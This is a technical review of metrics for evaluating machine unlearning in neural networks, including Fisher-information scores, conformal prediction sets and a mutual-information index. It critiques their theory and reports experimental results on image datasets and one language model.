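| Upper bound | $nF+Gm$ |

For a hundred forgotten images, the bound takes one gradient computation in place of a hundred.

The trace exceeds the squared gradient of the average loss by the variance of the gradients across images. With one image, the variance is zero, so the bound equals the score. With two images whose gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, the score is 4, but the average gradient is zero, so the bound is infinite. A low bound therefore guarantees a low score, but the score can also be low when the bound is high.

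The bound can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second method leaves both images with a gradient of 0.3. Its score is 11, which is worse than the first method's 4, but its bound is also 11, which is better than the first method's infinite bound. In Becker and Liebig's experiments, the bounds were about ten times larger than the scores but put forget sets of different sizes in the same order. They conclude that the bound is suitable for comparisons, though they tested only one small architecture and two small datasets.

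### Twenty networks per dataset

Becker and Liebig tested two hypotheses. The first was that applying an unlearning method to a trained model always lowers its score on the forget set. The second was that a lower score always means a less successful attack.

Alongside the digits, they used 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class, converted to greyscale. They trained fully connected networks on each dataset from twenty random initialisations, which gave forty original models. The class to forget was the 3s in MNIST and class 8 in CIFAR-10, and they removed 1, 10, 25, 50, 80 or 100 of its images. With six forget-set sizes per model, they ran each of the three methods (retraining, Fisher forgetting and amnesiac unlearning) 240 times. Each retrained network started from the same initial weights as its original model.

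Each combination of method, dataset and forget-set size produced twenty scores, one per original model. Becker and Liebig plot each group of twenty as a distribution on logarithmic axes, with a dashed curve beside it for the upper bounds. Each network's score is computed without the other nineteen.

The width of a curve shows how much the score varies when training on the same images starts from different random weights. It does not show how uncertain any one network's weights are, although the paper interprets the score in terms of epistemic uncertainty. It also does not show how much the results depend on the choice of class, because each dataset had only one class to forget. For Fisher forgetting, the width also includes variation from the method's random noise, because the method ran once on each original model for each forget-set size, with new noise each time.

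The curves also don't show which original and retrained models are paired. Each retrained network shares its initial weights with one original model, so an evaluator could compare their scores pair by pair. Two wide curves can overlap heavily even if retraining lowered the score in all twenty pairs.

### Results on the digits

Before any unlearning, scores on the original models were already higher and more variable for smaller forget sets. For a single image, they ranged from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{13}$. In the one-weight model, a score of $10^{13}$ would correspond to a wrong-label probability of about three in ten million, and networks that have fitted their training data perfectly can easily differ at that level. Larger sets give lower and steadier scores, as expected from a harmonic mean, because they are more likely to include a few images that the network fits less well. A drop in score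 as the forget set grows may therefore have little to do with forgetting.

Unlearning lowered the scores for every forget-set size except one image. With one image, the scores hardly changed after retraining or Fisher forgetting, and they rose after amnesiac unlearning. An evaluator can therefore learn almost nothing from the score when a person asks for one photograph to be deleted.

As more 3s were left out of the training data, the retrained networks' scores fell along with their accuracy on those 3s. A network trained without any 3s learns to classify every 3 as some other digit, which corresponds to a negative weight in the small example.

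Fisher forgetting lowered the scores slightly, by about the same amount for every forget-set size, and the networks still classified every forgotten 3 correctly. The result held for every noise setting Becker and Liebig tried. They attribute it to clipping in the published implementation, which limits the values in the Fisher approximation and so affects the noise. A slight loss of confidence would be enough to produce this small a drop in the scores, as the step from 4 to 3.5 did in the one-weight model.

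Amnesiac unlearning severely damaged the networks. The table shows their accuracy on the retain set and a rough estimate, based on the batch size of 32, of how many training updates the method undid.

| 3s removed | Updates undone | Accuracy on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 60% |
| 10 | 27% | 19% |
| 25 | 55% | 16% |
| 50 | 80% | 11% |
| 80 | 92% | 12% |
| 100 | 96% | 13% |

Undoing even one update in 32 lowered the networks' accuracy by 40 points. Their efficacy scores on the forget set were lower than the original models' when it held ten or more images, but the scores rose as the number of forgotten images grew. The size of the forget set can't explain this rise, because the original models' scores fell as the set grew.

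This led Becker and Liebig to reject the first hypothesis. Amnesiac unlearning gives the same weights whether it removes images all at once or in several steps, so someone who deletes the 3s in batches would see the score rise with later deletions.

They rejected the second hypothesis because of a membership inference attack they ran on all the networks. The attack became less successful after every method, and its success fell further as more images were forgotten. As the attack weakened, the score fell for retraining and Fisher forgetting but rose for amnesiac unlearning.

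Both hypotheses contained the word "always", so a single method was enough to refute them. Still, there is little evidence in their favour. Fisher forgetting barely changed the networks, so the score clearly behaved as intended only for retraining, where no score is needed.

Becker and Liebig report that the results for CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern, but these results add little. The original networks correctly classified only about 55% of the retained training images and 26% of the test images. After amnesiac unlearning, accuracy on the retained images was 10% or 11% for every forget-set size, even when the set contained a single image.

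### Where the untrained network falls

Becker and Liebig attribute the failure to the direction in which each method moves the weights. The retrained model is the target, and Fisher forgetting tries to blur the difference between the unlearned model and that target. Amnesiac unlearning instead moves the weights back towards their random starting values. They conclude that the score is useful for methods that move the weights towards the retrained model, and that other methods may need other metrics.

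Their comparison of scores for the whole class includes the networks before training, so it can be used to check this account. The untrained networks score lower than the original ones, so training raises the score. Amnesiac unlearning's scores start below those of the untrained networks and climb towards them as it undoes more updates.

Networks that still contained a good part of their training updates scored lower than an untrained network, which has seen no images and holds no information about the forgotten 3s. If the score ranked networks by how little of this information they hold, none should score lower than the untrained one. Scores in the one-weight model follow the same order: about 3,090 for a good fit, 4 for a guess and 1.04 for a confident error. A half-reverted network can be confidently wrong about a 3, and it becomes less confident in that error as its weights return to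 their starting values.

Direction therefore describes the pattern correctly, but I think the simpler explanation is how well each network fits the 3s, which applies to all three methods. Limiting the score to methods that move towards the retrained model is also impractical, because an evaluator would need to know which way a method moves before trusting the score, and that is much of what the score was supposed to reveal.

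Becker and Liebig's argument against relying on accuracy and attacks also applies to the score. They describe a network with one part that extracts features and another that classifies them. Resetting only the classifier would ruin the network's performance but leave all the information in the features. It would also make the network fit the forget set badly, which would probably lower the score.

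### Separating forgetting from general damage

*A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (2022) gives the formula with the correct direction, but objects that the score measures an overall reduction in information, not the information specific to the forgotten data. Amnesiac unlearning supports this objection. Although the score is calculated only on the forget set, damage to the whole network also raises the gradients on that set. The survey advises reporting accuracy alongside the score, which would have shown that the networks were badly damaged.

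Another remedy is to compute the Fisher information on other data too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) does this for language models, using the same squared gradients. It keeps all the diagonal entries, one per weight, as a vector and measures the distance between the original and unlearned models' vectors as a percentage of the original vector's length. It repeats the measurement on text the model should retain from the same field, and on general text.

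In one test, they applied an unlearning method called RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The list moved by 7.1% on the text to forget, 6.0% on the related text and 0.2% on general text. A variant of the method moved it by 6.4% on the text to forget and 6.6% on the related text. Both methods therefore affected the related text about as much as the text to forget, which a score computed only on the text to forget could not have shown.

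This measure counts both increases and decreases in the squared gradients as movement, so neither direction is good or bad. Ataee and Triantafillou interpret a large shift as evidence that the model's structure changed, but say explicitly that it does not prove the knowledge is gone.

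## Whether the Fisher trace measures information or epistemic uncertainty

Becker and Liebig's score has to rank one model above another, so they, unlike Ataee and Triantafillou, had to choose whether higher or lower values are better. They justified their choice by appealing to epistemic uncertainty. That justification doesn't hold as written, but there is a better argument for the same choice.

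### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers. Nobody can predict whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, however much they know about the coin. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but could find out from a dictionary.

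In handwritten digit recognition, a smudge that could be a 3 or an 8 creates aleatoric uncertainty, because it stays ambiguous however many digits the network has trained on. If the network is unsure about a 3 because the handwriting style is unfamiliar, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more examples of that style would resolve it. The boundary depends on what is held fixed, since a sharper scan might resolve the smudge too. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the two-way division with a finer one.

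For neural networks, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the weights. A Bayesian network has a posterior, a probability distribution over weights given the training data, and a wider posterior means more uncertainty. A cheaper approach is to train several networks (an ensemble) and see how much their predictions disagree. The mutual information between the label $y$ of an image $x$ and the weights $w$ puts a number on the disagreement:

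$$I(y;w\mid x)=H\big[\mathbb E_w\,p(y\mid x,w)\big]-\mathbb E_w\,H\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose one network assigns an image a 0.9 probability of being a "3" and a 0.1 probability of being an "8", and another assigns the reverse. The averaged prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the epistemic uncertainty. If both networks had predicted 50–50, all of the uncertainty would be aleatoric.

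A single network can't provide this split because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain, it outputs probabilities but no information about how reliable they are. Becker and Liebig's twenty networks per dataset would have been enough for an ensemble measure.

### One number, three interpretations

Becker and Liebig's reasoning goes as follows:

1. The trace of the Fisher information is the amount of information that the weights carry about a dataset.
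2. It is also the degree to which the weights can vary while still describing the dataset equally well.
3. It is also the epistemic uncertainty of the weights with respect to the dataset.
4. Forgetting should lower the information about the forget set and raise the uncertainty.
5. The score is the reciprocal of the trace, so a lower score is better.

Forgetting should lower the trace if it measures information and raise it if it measures uncertainty, so it can't measure both. Becker and Liebig could drop the claim about information and keep the formula, because the score's direction relies only on the uncertainty interpretation. But standard theory also contradicts their claims about room to vary and uncertainty.

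In statistics, Fisher information describes how precisely data determine an unknown parameter. If a coin lands on heads with probability $\theta$, then $n$ tosses carry Fisher information $n/(\theta(1-\theta))$ about $\theta$. No unbiased estimate of $\theta$ can have a variance below the reciprocal of this number (the Cramér–Rao bound). For a fair coin, 100 tosses give a Fisher information of 400, so the estimate's standard deviation is at least 0.05. With 400 tosses, the information is 1,600 and the limit falls to 0.025. More Fisher information therefore means less uncertainty about the parameter.

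Becker and Liebig cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman for the claim that the trace is epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that a flat likelihood, where many parameter values fit about equally well, reflects high uncertainty. They then suggest summarising the Fisher matrix by its "trace (of the inverse)", among other options. The inverse is essential, because a larger trace of the Fisher matrix itself indicates less uncertainty. The words in brackets are easy to miss, which may explain the mistake.

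The Laplace approximation applies the same idea to networks by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the sum of a prior term and the curvature of the loss over all the training data, which is often approximated by the Fisher information. Suppose the one-weight logistic model from the discussion of the Fisher score is trained on 100 examples with input 1, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0. The best weight is 0, and each example adds 0.25 to the curvature. If the prior term is 1, the variance of the weight is 1/26, or 0.038. Deleting half of the examples with each label raises the variance to 1/13.5, or 0.074.

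Deleting data therefore raises epistemic uncertainty by reducing the total Fisher information of the training data. Becker and Liebig's trace doesn't reflect this reduction because it is an average per example, which equals 0.25 both before and after the deletion.

Achille and colleagues give the information interpretation some support. They count a weight as holding more information when it tolerates less noise, which corresponds to a larger Fisher value. But Becker and Liebig would have to reverse the score's direction to adopt this interpretation.

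### The best case for the score

A better defence considers uncertainty about the forget set's labels instead of uncertainty about the weights. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) studies methods that choose which data a model should train on next. It shows that several of them, including methods based on Fisher information and on the length of gradients, approximate information-theoretic quantities such as the mutual information between a prediction and the weights. When the posterior is narrow, with covariance $\Sigma$, the approximation is roughly

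$$I(y;w\mid x)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(F(x)\,\Sigma\big),$$

where $F(x)$ is the Fisher information for one image. Learning the image's label would reveal a lot about the weights if the prediction is sensitive to them and they are still uncertain.

If the posterior has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the right-hand side is $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace. In the one-weight model with a standard deviation of 0.2, that product is 0.005 nats when the weight is 0 and 0.00035 nats when the weight is 4. Under this interpretation, a high trace on the forget set means that the model would learn a lot from those images, as expected if it had forgotten them, so the score's direction is correct.

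The defence depends on two conditions that Becker and Liebig's score doesn't meet. First, the models being compared must have the same posterior variance, but losing data should widen the posterior, and a single network gives no estimate of that variance. Second, the formula requires the true Fisher information, whereas Becker and Liebig use the empirical version.

### True and empirical Fisher information

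The true Fisher information averages squared gradients over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, while the empirical version uses the labels in the dataset. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical version, despite its name, isn't an estimate of the true one. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the version with the model's labels, so the name can refer to different quantities in different papers. Becker and Liebig cite *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) for their approximation, but that paper warns that the two versions differ in important ways.

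In the one-weight model, label 1 has probability $p$ and squared gradient $(1-p)^2$, and label 0 has probability $1-p$ and squared gradient $p^2$. The true Fisher information is therefore $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$.

| Weight | Probability of the correct label | Score with empirical Fisher | True Fisher information | Score with true Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | about 3,090 | 0.018 | 57 |
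| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.018 | 57 |

With the true version, the best score goes to a model that guesses rather than one that is confidently wrong. However, the score no longer distinguishes confidently right models from confidently wrong ones. A network retrained without any 3s may confidently classify a 3 as an 8, and its score could be as bad as the original network's. In this small model, $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the predicted label, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman would class as aleatoric uncertainty.

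Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical and true versions differ when a model fits its data perfectly. The empirical version goes to zero because every gradient does, while the true version approaches the curvature of the loss. This helps explain how Becker and Liebig's scores could reach $10^{13}$. In the one-weight model, a score of $10^{13}$ with the empirical version would be only about 3 million with the true version.

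The two versions converge if the model can represent the real relation between images and labels and has enough data for its size. Kunstner and colleagues consider this unlikely for large networks. High accuracy doesn't guarantee convergence. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical version was a poor approximation for models with at least 85% accuracy and a good one for a model with 73%. These conditions are even less likely to hold on a forget set after over-unlearning, when the model gives a low probability to nearly every label in that set.

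Estimating the true Fisher information takes no more computation than estimating the empirical version, because drawing one label per image from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate. But Becker and Liebig's upper bound, which takes less computation than the score, would be looser with these labels. The gradients of different images would tend to cancel, so for fifty images the bound would typically be about fifty times the score.

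Kunstner and colleagues suggest that "empirical Fisher" may be a misnomer for the second moment of the gradient. For the forget set, this is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, computed using the images' labels. It measures neither the information in the weights nor the uncertainty about them.

### Rescaling the layers

Even with the true Fisher information, the trace depends on how a network divides its computation between layers. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) use this property to change a network's weights without changing its predictions. They multiply one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide the next layer's by $\alpha$.

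The gradients change even though the predictions don't. The first layer's gradients shrink by a factor of $\alpha$ and the second layer's grow by the same factor. If the two layers contributed $T_1$ and $T_2$ to the trace, they now contribute

$$\frac{T_1}{\alpha^2}+\alpha^2\,T_2.$$

The effect can be large even in a network with just one weight $a$ before a ReLU and one weight $b$ after it. The table gives Becker and Liebig's score for this network, using an example with input 1 and label 1.

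| $a$ | $b$ | Probability of the correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.982 | 386 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.982 | 7.7 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.982 | 0.077 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.13 |

The networks in the first three rows give the same answer to every possible input, but their scores differ by a factor of 5,000. The third network has forgotten nothing, yet it scores better than the fourth, which is confidently wrong.

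Becker and Liebig's networks have five fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so anyone could lower their scores by rescaling layers. An unlearning method is unlikely to lower them as much by accident. Networks retrained from the same initial weights with the same settings probably have layers of similar scale, which makes comparisons among them safer. But a method that adds noise or subtracts stored updates may change one layer more than another, and some of the change in score may be due to scale alone.

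Some curvature-based measures avoid this weakness. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) reports that rescaling a two-layer ReLU network changed the curvature values but not the relation between the most curved directions and the boundary between classes. The mutual-information formula also stays the same under rescaling if $\Sigma$ changes along with the weights, because the two sets of factors cancel, but the trace alone contains no $\Sigma$ to offset the change in the weights.

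### Output entropy

Measures based on the network's outputs avoid the rescaling problem. The simplest is the average entropy of the predictions on the forget set, which needs neither labels nor gradients. Golatkar and colleagues plotted this entropy to look for the Streisand effect.

The entropy of one network's output doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. High entropy on a forgotten image of a 3 may only mean that the digit is smudged. Low entropy doesn't prove that the network retains information about the image, because networks often make confident predictions on kinds of input they weren't trained on. Suppose several networks train without any 3s, and half of them classify a certain 3 as an 8 and the other half as a 5, each with probability 0.9. Every network's entropy is low, but their disagreement shows that the training data didn't determine how to classify the image. An evaluator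 with only one unlearned network would see the low entropy but not the disagreement.

### Conformal prediction sets

Shi and colleagues look beyond the network's top answer with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. Each label's score is one minus its probability. The procedure scores the correct labels of calibration images that the model didn't train on, and uses the value that 95% of those scores fall below as a threshold. A new image's set contains every label that scores below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, for example, the set contains every label with a probability above 0.1. For new images of the same kind as the calibration images, the set includes the correct label about 95% of the time.

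Shi and colleagues call it "fake forgetting" when a model misclassifies a forget-set image but still includes the correct label in its prediction set. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network. They removed a random 10% or 50% of the training images and calibrated on 2,000 others.

| Share removed | Model | Misclassified forget-set images | Correct label still in the set |
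|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrained | 431 | 132 (30.6%) |
| 10% | Fine-tuning | 192 | 112 (58.3%) |
| 10% | Random labels | 380 | 173 (45.5%) |
| 50% | Retrained | 2,745 | 1,573 (57.3%) |
| 50% | Fine-tuning | 647 | 431 (66.6%) |
| 50% | Random labels | 2,625 | 1,795 (68.4%) |

The rows for the retrained models matter most for interpreting the others. Those models never trained on the forget set, so a correct label in their prediction sets can't be a trace of it. Shi and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming retraining produces fake forgetting, and they conclude that accuracy is an unreliable measure for any method. But by the same reasoning, a correct label in an unlearned model's prediction set doesn't show that the model remembers the image. Correct labels could be evidence of that only if they appear more often than in the retrained model's sets.

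Their metric, the Conformal Ratio, divides coverage (the share of images whose set includes the correct label) by the average size of the sets. A lower ratio on the forget set is meant to indicate stronger forgetting. They offer two ways to use it: for privacy, the ratio should be close to the retrained model's, and for removing biased or outdated information, it should be as low as possible. These are some of their results for removing a tenth of CIFAR-10:

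| Model | Coverage of the forget set | Average set size | Conformal Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.941 | 1.089 | 0.864 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.994 | 1.008 | 0.986 |
| Random labels | 0.970 | 1.242 | 0.788 |
| SalUn | 0.987 | 1.132 | 0.872 |

The retrained model's coverage is close to 95% because it was trained on neither the forget set nor the calibration images. Fine-tuning leaves coverage at 99.4%, which suggests that the model still responds to the forget set as it does to training data. Coverage is therefore informative when compared with the retrained model's.

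Dividing coverage by set size makes the result harder to interpret. The random-labels method has the lowest ratio in the table only because its sets include more wrong labels. They also include the correct label more often than the retrained model's sets do. The effect is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, the random-labels method averaged 18 labels per set and had a ratio of 0.054, compared with 1.9 labels and 0.503 for retraining, and its coverage was again higher. A network that guessed at random among ten classes would need nearly all ten labels in each set, so its ratio would be about 0.1.

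The ratio can also match the retrained model's by coincidence. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's ratio comes closest to the retrained model's, but its coverage and set size are both larger, and the two differences nearly cancel in the ratio. In the same experiment, SalUn's result on a membership inference attack was 29 points from the retrained model's, the widest gap of any method. Reporting coverage and set size separately would avoid this problem.

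Shi and colleagues also train models to push the correct label out of the set. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the gap in forget-set error between fine-tuning and retraining from 4.8 points to 0.7. They calibrate the training and the evaluation on separate images, but coverage is no longer an independent check once a method has been trained to lower it. Their comparison of the whole distribution of label scores on the forget set with the distribution on calibration images is more useful for evaluation. The two should look alike if the model treats the forget set as new, and checking this requires no retrained model. It does require calibration images that resemble the forget set, a condition that Shi and colleagues acknowledge may fail in unlearning.

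*Conformal Unlearning* (2025) drops the retrained model as a reference. It instead limits how often the prediction sets may miss the correct label on the retain set to $\alpha$, and requires them to miss it on the forget set at a minimum rate of $\beta$. Any weights that meet both conditions count as successful unlearning, which avoids the objection that different datasets can lead to nearly the same weights. However, a retrained model can fail this definition. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the retrained model's sets missed the correct label for only 5.9% of the forget set, so it would fail for any $\beta$ above 0.059. A high $\beta$ makes sense for suppressing a concept, but for a random selection of photographs it requires over-unlearning.

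### Checking a measure of epistemic uncertainty

Measures of epistemic uncertainty are hard to validate because datasets contain no true values to compare them with. Even the mutual information between label and weights is disputed as a measure, and Wimmer, Sale and colleagues identify incoherencies in this use of it in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Researchers usually test such measures indirectly, for example by checking whether they can detect inputs unlike the training data or help choose useful images to label next (active learning).

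Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, checked these tests against a more direct one. They define epistemic uncertainty as regret, which is how much a model's expected loss on an input exceeds the best possible predictor's. For a Bayesian model whose loss is the negative log-probability, the mutual information between label and weights equals the expected regret. Measuring actual regret requires the true label probabilities, so they used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 images.

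Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty by how well each identified the inputs with high regret. This ranking had a correlation of 0.18 with the methods' ranking in active learning. Its correlation with their ranking at detecting unfamiliar inputs was 0.18 when those inputs resembled the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. Random variation doesn't explain the disagreement, since the regret rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93. They conclude that researchers must state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to inform.

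Neither the Fisher score nor the Conformal Ratio has passed a direct test of whether it detects a model's remaining dependence on the forget set. Becker and Liebig compared the Fisher score with a membership inference attack, and the relation between the two reversed for amnesiac unlearning. Shi and colleagues point to correct labels that remain in the prediction sets, but the Conformal Ratio counts those same labels, so they aren't independent evidence. Their heat maps show which image regions influence a prediction, and in their examples these regions moved away from the object once the correct label had left the prediction set. This suggests that the network had stopped using the object's features, but a model retrained without a few photographs of the object would have no reason to stop using them.

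Even a perfect measure of regret wouldn't show whether a model learned from the forgotten images, because regret depends only on how well the model predicts them. For example, a network retrained without half of the 3s still classifies most of those 3s correctly, so its regret on them is probably small.

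## Mutual information between internal features and the forget label

Jeon and colleagues built a very fast unlearning method that changes only a network's last layer, then developed a score to detect the information such a method leaves in the other layers. Their Information Difference Index (IDI) estimates how much information a network's internal features contain about whether an image belongs to the forget set, and scales the result against the original and retrained models.

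### Changing only the last layer

The fast method, head distillation, splits a network into an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a head, which turns the features into a score for each class. It leaves the encoder unchanged and trains the head to copy the original model's outputs, with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. The head therefore learns to give that class a probability near zero and to divide the rest among the other classes, much as a retrained model would.

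Jeon and colleagues used head distillation to make ResNet-18, whose head is a single linear layer, forget one class of CIFAR-10. This took 6.2 seconds, while five other methods took between three and six and a half minutes. The resulting model's output probabilities were the second closest to the retrained model's. A membership inference attack labelled 2% of the forget set as training data for this model, compared with 11% for the retrained model. That gap of nearly nine points isn't small, but the other five methods were further from 11%. An evaluator relying on these output-based tests would have ranked head distillation at or near the top.

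The encoder still contained everything it had learned about the class. To measure how much the other methods had left behind, Jeon and colleagues gave each model a new, randomly initialised head and trained only that head on a random 2% of the training set (1,000 images, about 100 of them from the forgotten class). Accuracy on unseen images of that class was above 82% for random labels, SalUn and Bad Teacher, but no more than 41% for the retrained model. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so even the encoder trained without the class produced features that helped to recognise it.

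### Estimating information with a trained critic

IDI estimates mutual information instead of measuring the accuracy of a new head. Let $Y$ be 1 if an image belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Z_\ell$ be the features that layer $\ell$ produces for the image. IDI estimates $I(Z_\ell;Y)$ across images, with the network's weights fixed.

The estimate uses InfoNCE, a training objective that rewards a model for matching each item with its correct partner. Here the items are features and the partners are labels. For a batch of $K$ images with features $z_k$ and labels $y_k$, the estimate is

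$$\hat I=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{f(z_k)\cdot g(y_k)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(z_k)\cdot g(y_j)}}.$$

The function $g$ maps each label to one of two trainable vectors. The critic $f$ is a network that turns features into a vector of the same length. The numerator is large when an image's features match its own label, and the denominator averages the match over all the labels in the batch. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ to maximize $\hat I$. On average, $\hat I$ is a lower bound on the mutual information.

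Jeon and colleagues build the critic from the network itself. To measure layer $\ell$, they freeze the layers up to and including $\ell$, reset the remaining encoder layers to random weights, and add a linear layer. They then train the reset layers and the linear layer on images from both the forget and retain sets.

With only two labels, the formula reduces to something more familiar. If a share $q$ of the batch has label 1, the denominator for an image with features $z$ is $q\,e^{f(z)\cdot g(1)}+(1-q)\,e^{f(z)\cdot g(0)}$. Write $p(1\mid z)$ for the first of these terms divided by their sum, and $p(0\mid z)$ for the second divided by their sum. These are the probabilities that a classifier would assign to the two labels. Each fraction in the estimate is then the probability of the image's correct label divided by that label's share of the batch, so

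$$\hat I=H(q)-\Big(-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(y_k\mid z_k)\Big),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the labels in the batch. The estimate is the entropy of the forget label minus the loss of a classifier trained to predict it.

If the forget set is one class of ten, the label's entropy is 0.47 bits. A classifier that separates the class perfectly gives an estimate equal to that entropy, and one with a loss of 0.1 bits gives 0.37 bits. The estimate can't exceed the entropy, because a classifier's loss can't be negative. Jeon and colleagues observe that their estimates lie between zero and the label's entropy and take this as support for using InfoNCE, but the upper limit doesn't test the method.

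### The index

For each model, the index adds up the estimates over the encoder's layers. It then divides the unlearned model's excess over the retrained model by the original model's excess:

$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell\big(I(Z_\ell^{(u)};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{(r)};Y)\big)}{\sum_\ell\big(I(Z_\ell^{(o)};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{(r)};Y)\big)}.$$

The letters $u$, $r$ and $o$ stand for the unlearned, retrained and original models. Here is an invented example with three layers, in bits:

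| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.35 |
| Unlearned | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 1.24 |
| Retrained | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.08 |

The unlearned model exceeds the retrained model by 0.16, and the original exceeds the retrained model by 0.27, so the index is 0.16/0.27, or 0.59. Unlearning has closed about two fifths of the gap.

An index of 1 means that the features carry as much information about the forget label as the original model's do. Head distillation always scores 1, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. An index of 0 means that the total equals the retrained model's. This doesn't establish that removal is complete or that the model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, although Jeon and colleagues describe it in those terms. For example, a model with 0.40, 0.38 and 0.30 bits in the three layers has the same total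 as the retrained model, 1.08 bits, but its last layer carries more information about the label. A difference between totals also can't show whether two models hold the same information. Scores that decompose information across both models address that question.

A negative index means that the features contain less information about the forget label than the retrained model's features do. Jeon and colleagues call this over-unlearning. The index can also exceed 1 if unlearning makes the forgotten class easier to separate than it was before.

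In practice, the sum covers only the last two blocks of layers in ResNet-18 and the last three in ResNet-50 and vision transformers (ViTs), because earlier layers hardly differ between the original and retrained models. With this shortcut, the index for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 takes less than five minutes to compute.

### Results across datasets and architectures

The main results are for forgetting one class of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and five classes of ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) with ResNet-50. Two of the methods, CF-10 and EU-10, train only the last ten layers on the retain set. CF-10 fine-tunes those layers, while EU-10 retrains them from scratch. COLA is Jeon and colleagues' own method.

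| Method | IDI, CIFAR-10 | IDI, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.152 |
| Head distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| CF-10 | −0.060 | 0.608 |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | −0.051 |

SCRUB and CF-10 look almost perfect on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they leave more than half of the gap. Fine-tuning does better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The two experiments differ in dataset, architecture and number of forgotten classes, so the table can't show which of these explains the changes.

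The appendix to Jeon and colleagues' paper shows that architecture alone can change a method's standing. When the task is to forget one class of CIFAR-10, CF-10 scores −0.060 with ResNet-18 and 0.579 with ResNet-50, probably because ten layers are a much smaller part of the larger network. On the same task, SCRUB scores −0.056 and 0.067 with the two ResNets but 0.907 with a vision transformer. On ImageNet, it scores −0.846 with a vision transformer. A single good result for SCRUB is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another network.

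The index often disagrees with the membership inference attack. On ImageNet, fine-tuning only the last five layers brought the attack's result to 10.2%, close to the retrained model's 9.4%, but the index was 0.701.

A low index can also come from general damage to the model. EU-10's index is close to zero on ImageNet, but its test accuracy is 66%, ten points below the retrained model's. Jeon and colleagues warn against using the index alone for this reason.

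COLA, short for "collapse and align", does better on both counts. Its first stage trains the encoder to pull retain-set images of the same class into tight clusters. The method never uses the forget set, but as the clusters shrink, the forgotten class's features fall into the clusters of other classes. The second stage trains the whole network normally on the retain set to restore its accuracy. On ImageNet, COLA's test accuracy is slightly above the retrained model's. Its low index is weaker evidence than it would be for the other methods, because COLA directly targets the separation between classes that the index measures.

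### What varied across the five trials

Each figure is an average over five trials that Jeon and colleagues describe as independent. The standard deviations are small (0.008 for SCRUB on CIFAR-10 and 0.011 on ImageNet), which Jeon and colleagues present as evidence that the index is stable despite the randomness of unlearning.

They don't say that the training seed changed between trials, and several details suggest it didn't. They describe their set-up as requiring two models, one original and one retrained. They report standard deviations for the accuracies of the unlearned models, but not for the accuracies of these two. The mutual-information estimates for the original and retrained models do have standard deviations, but training a new critic on the same network would be enough to produce them.

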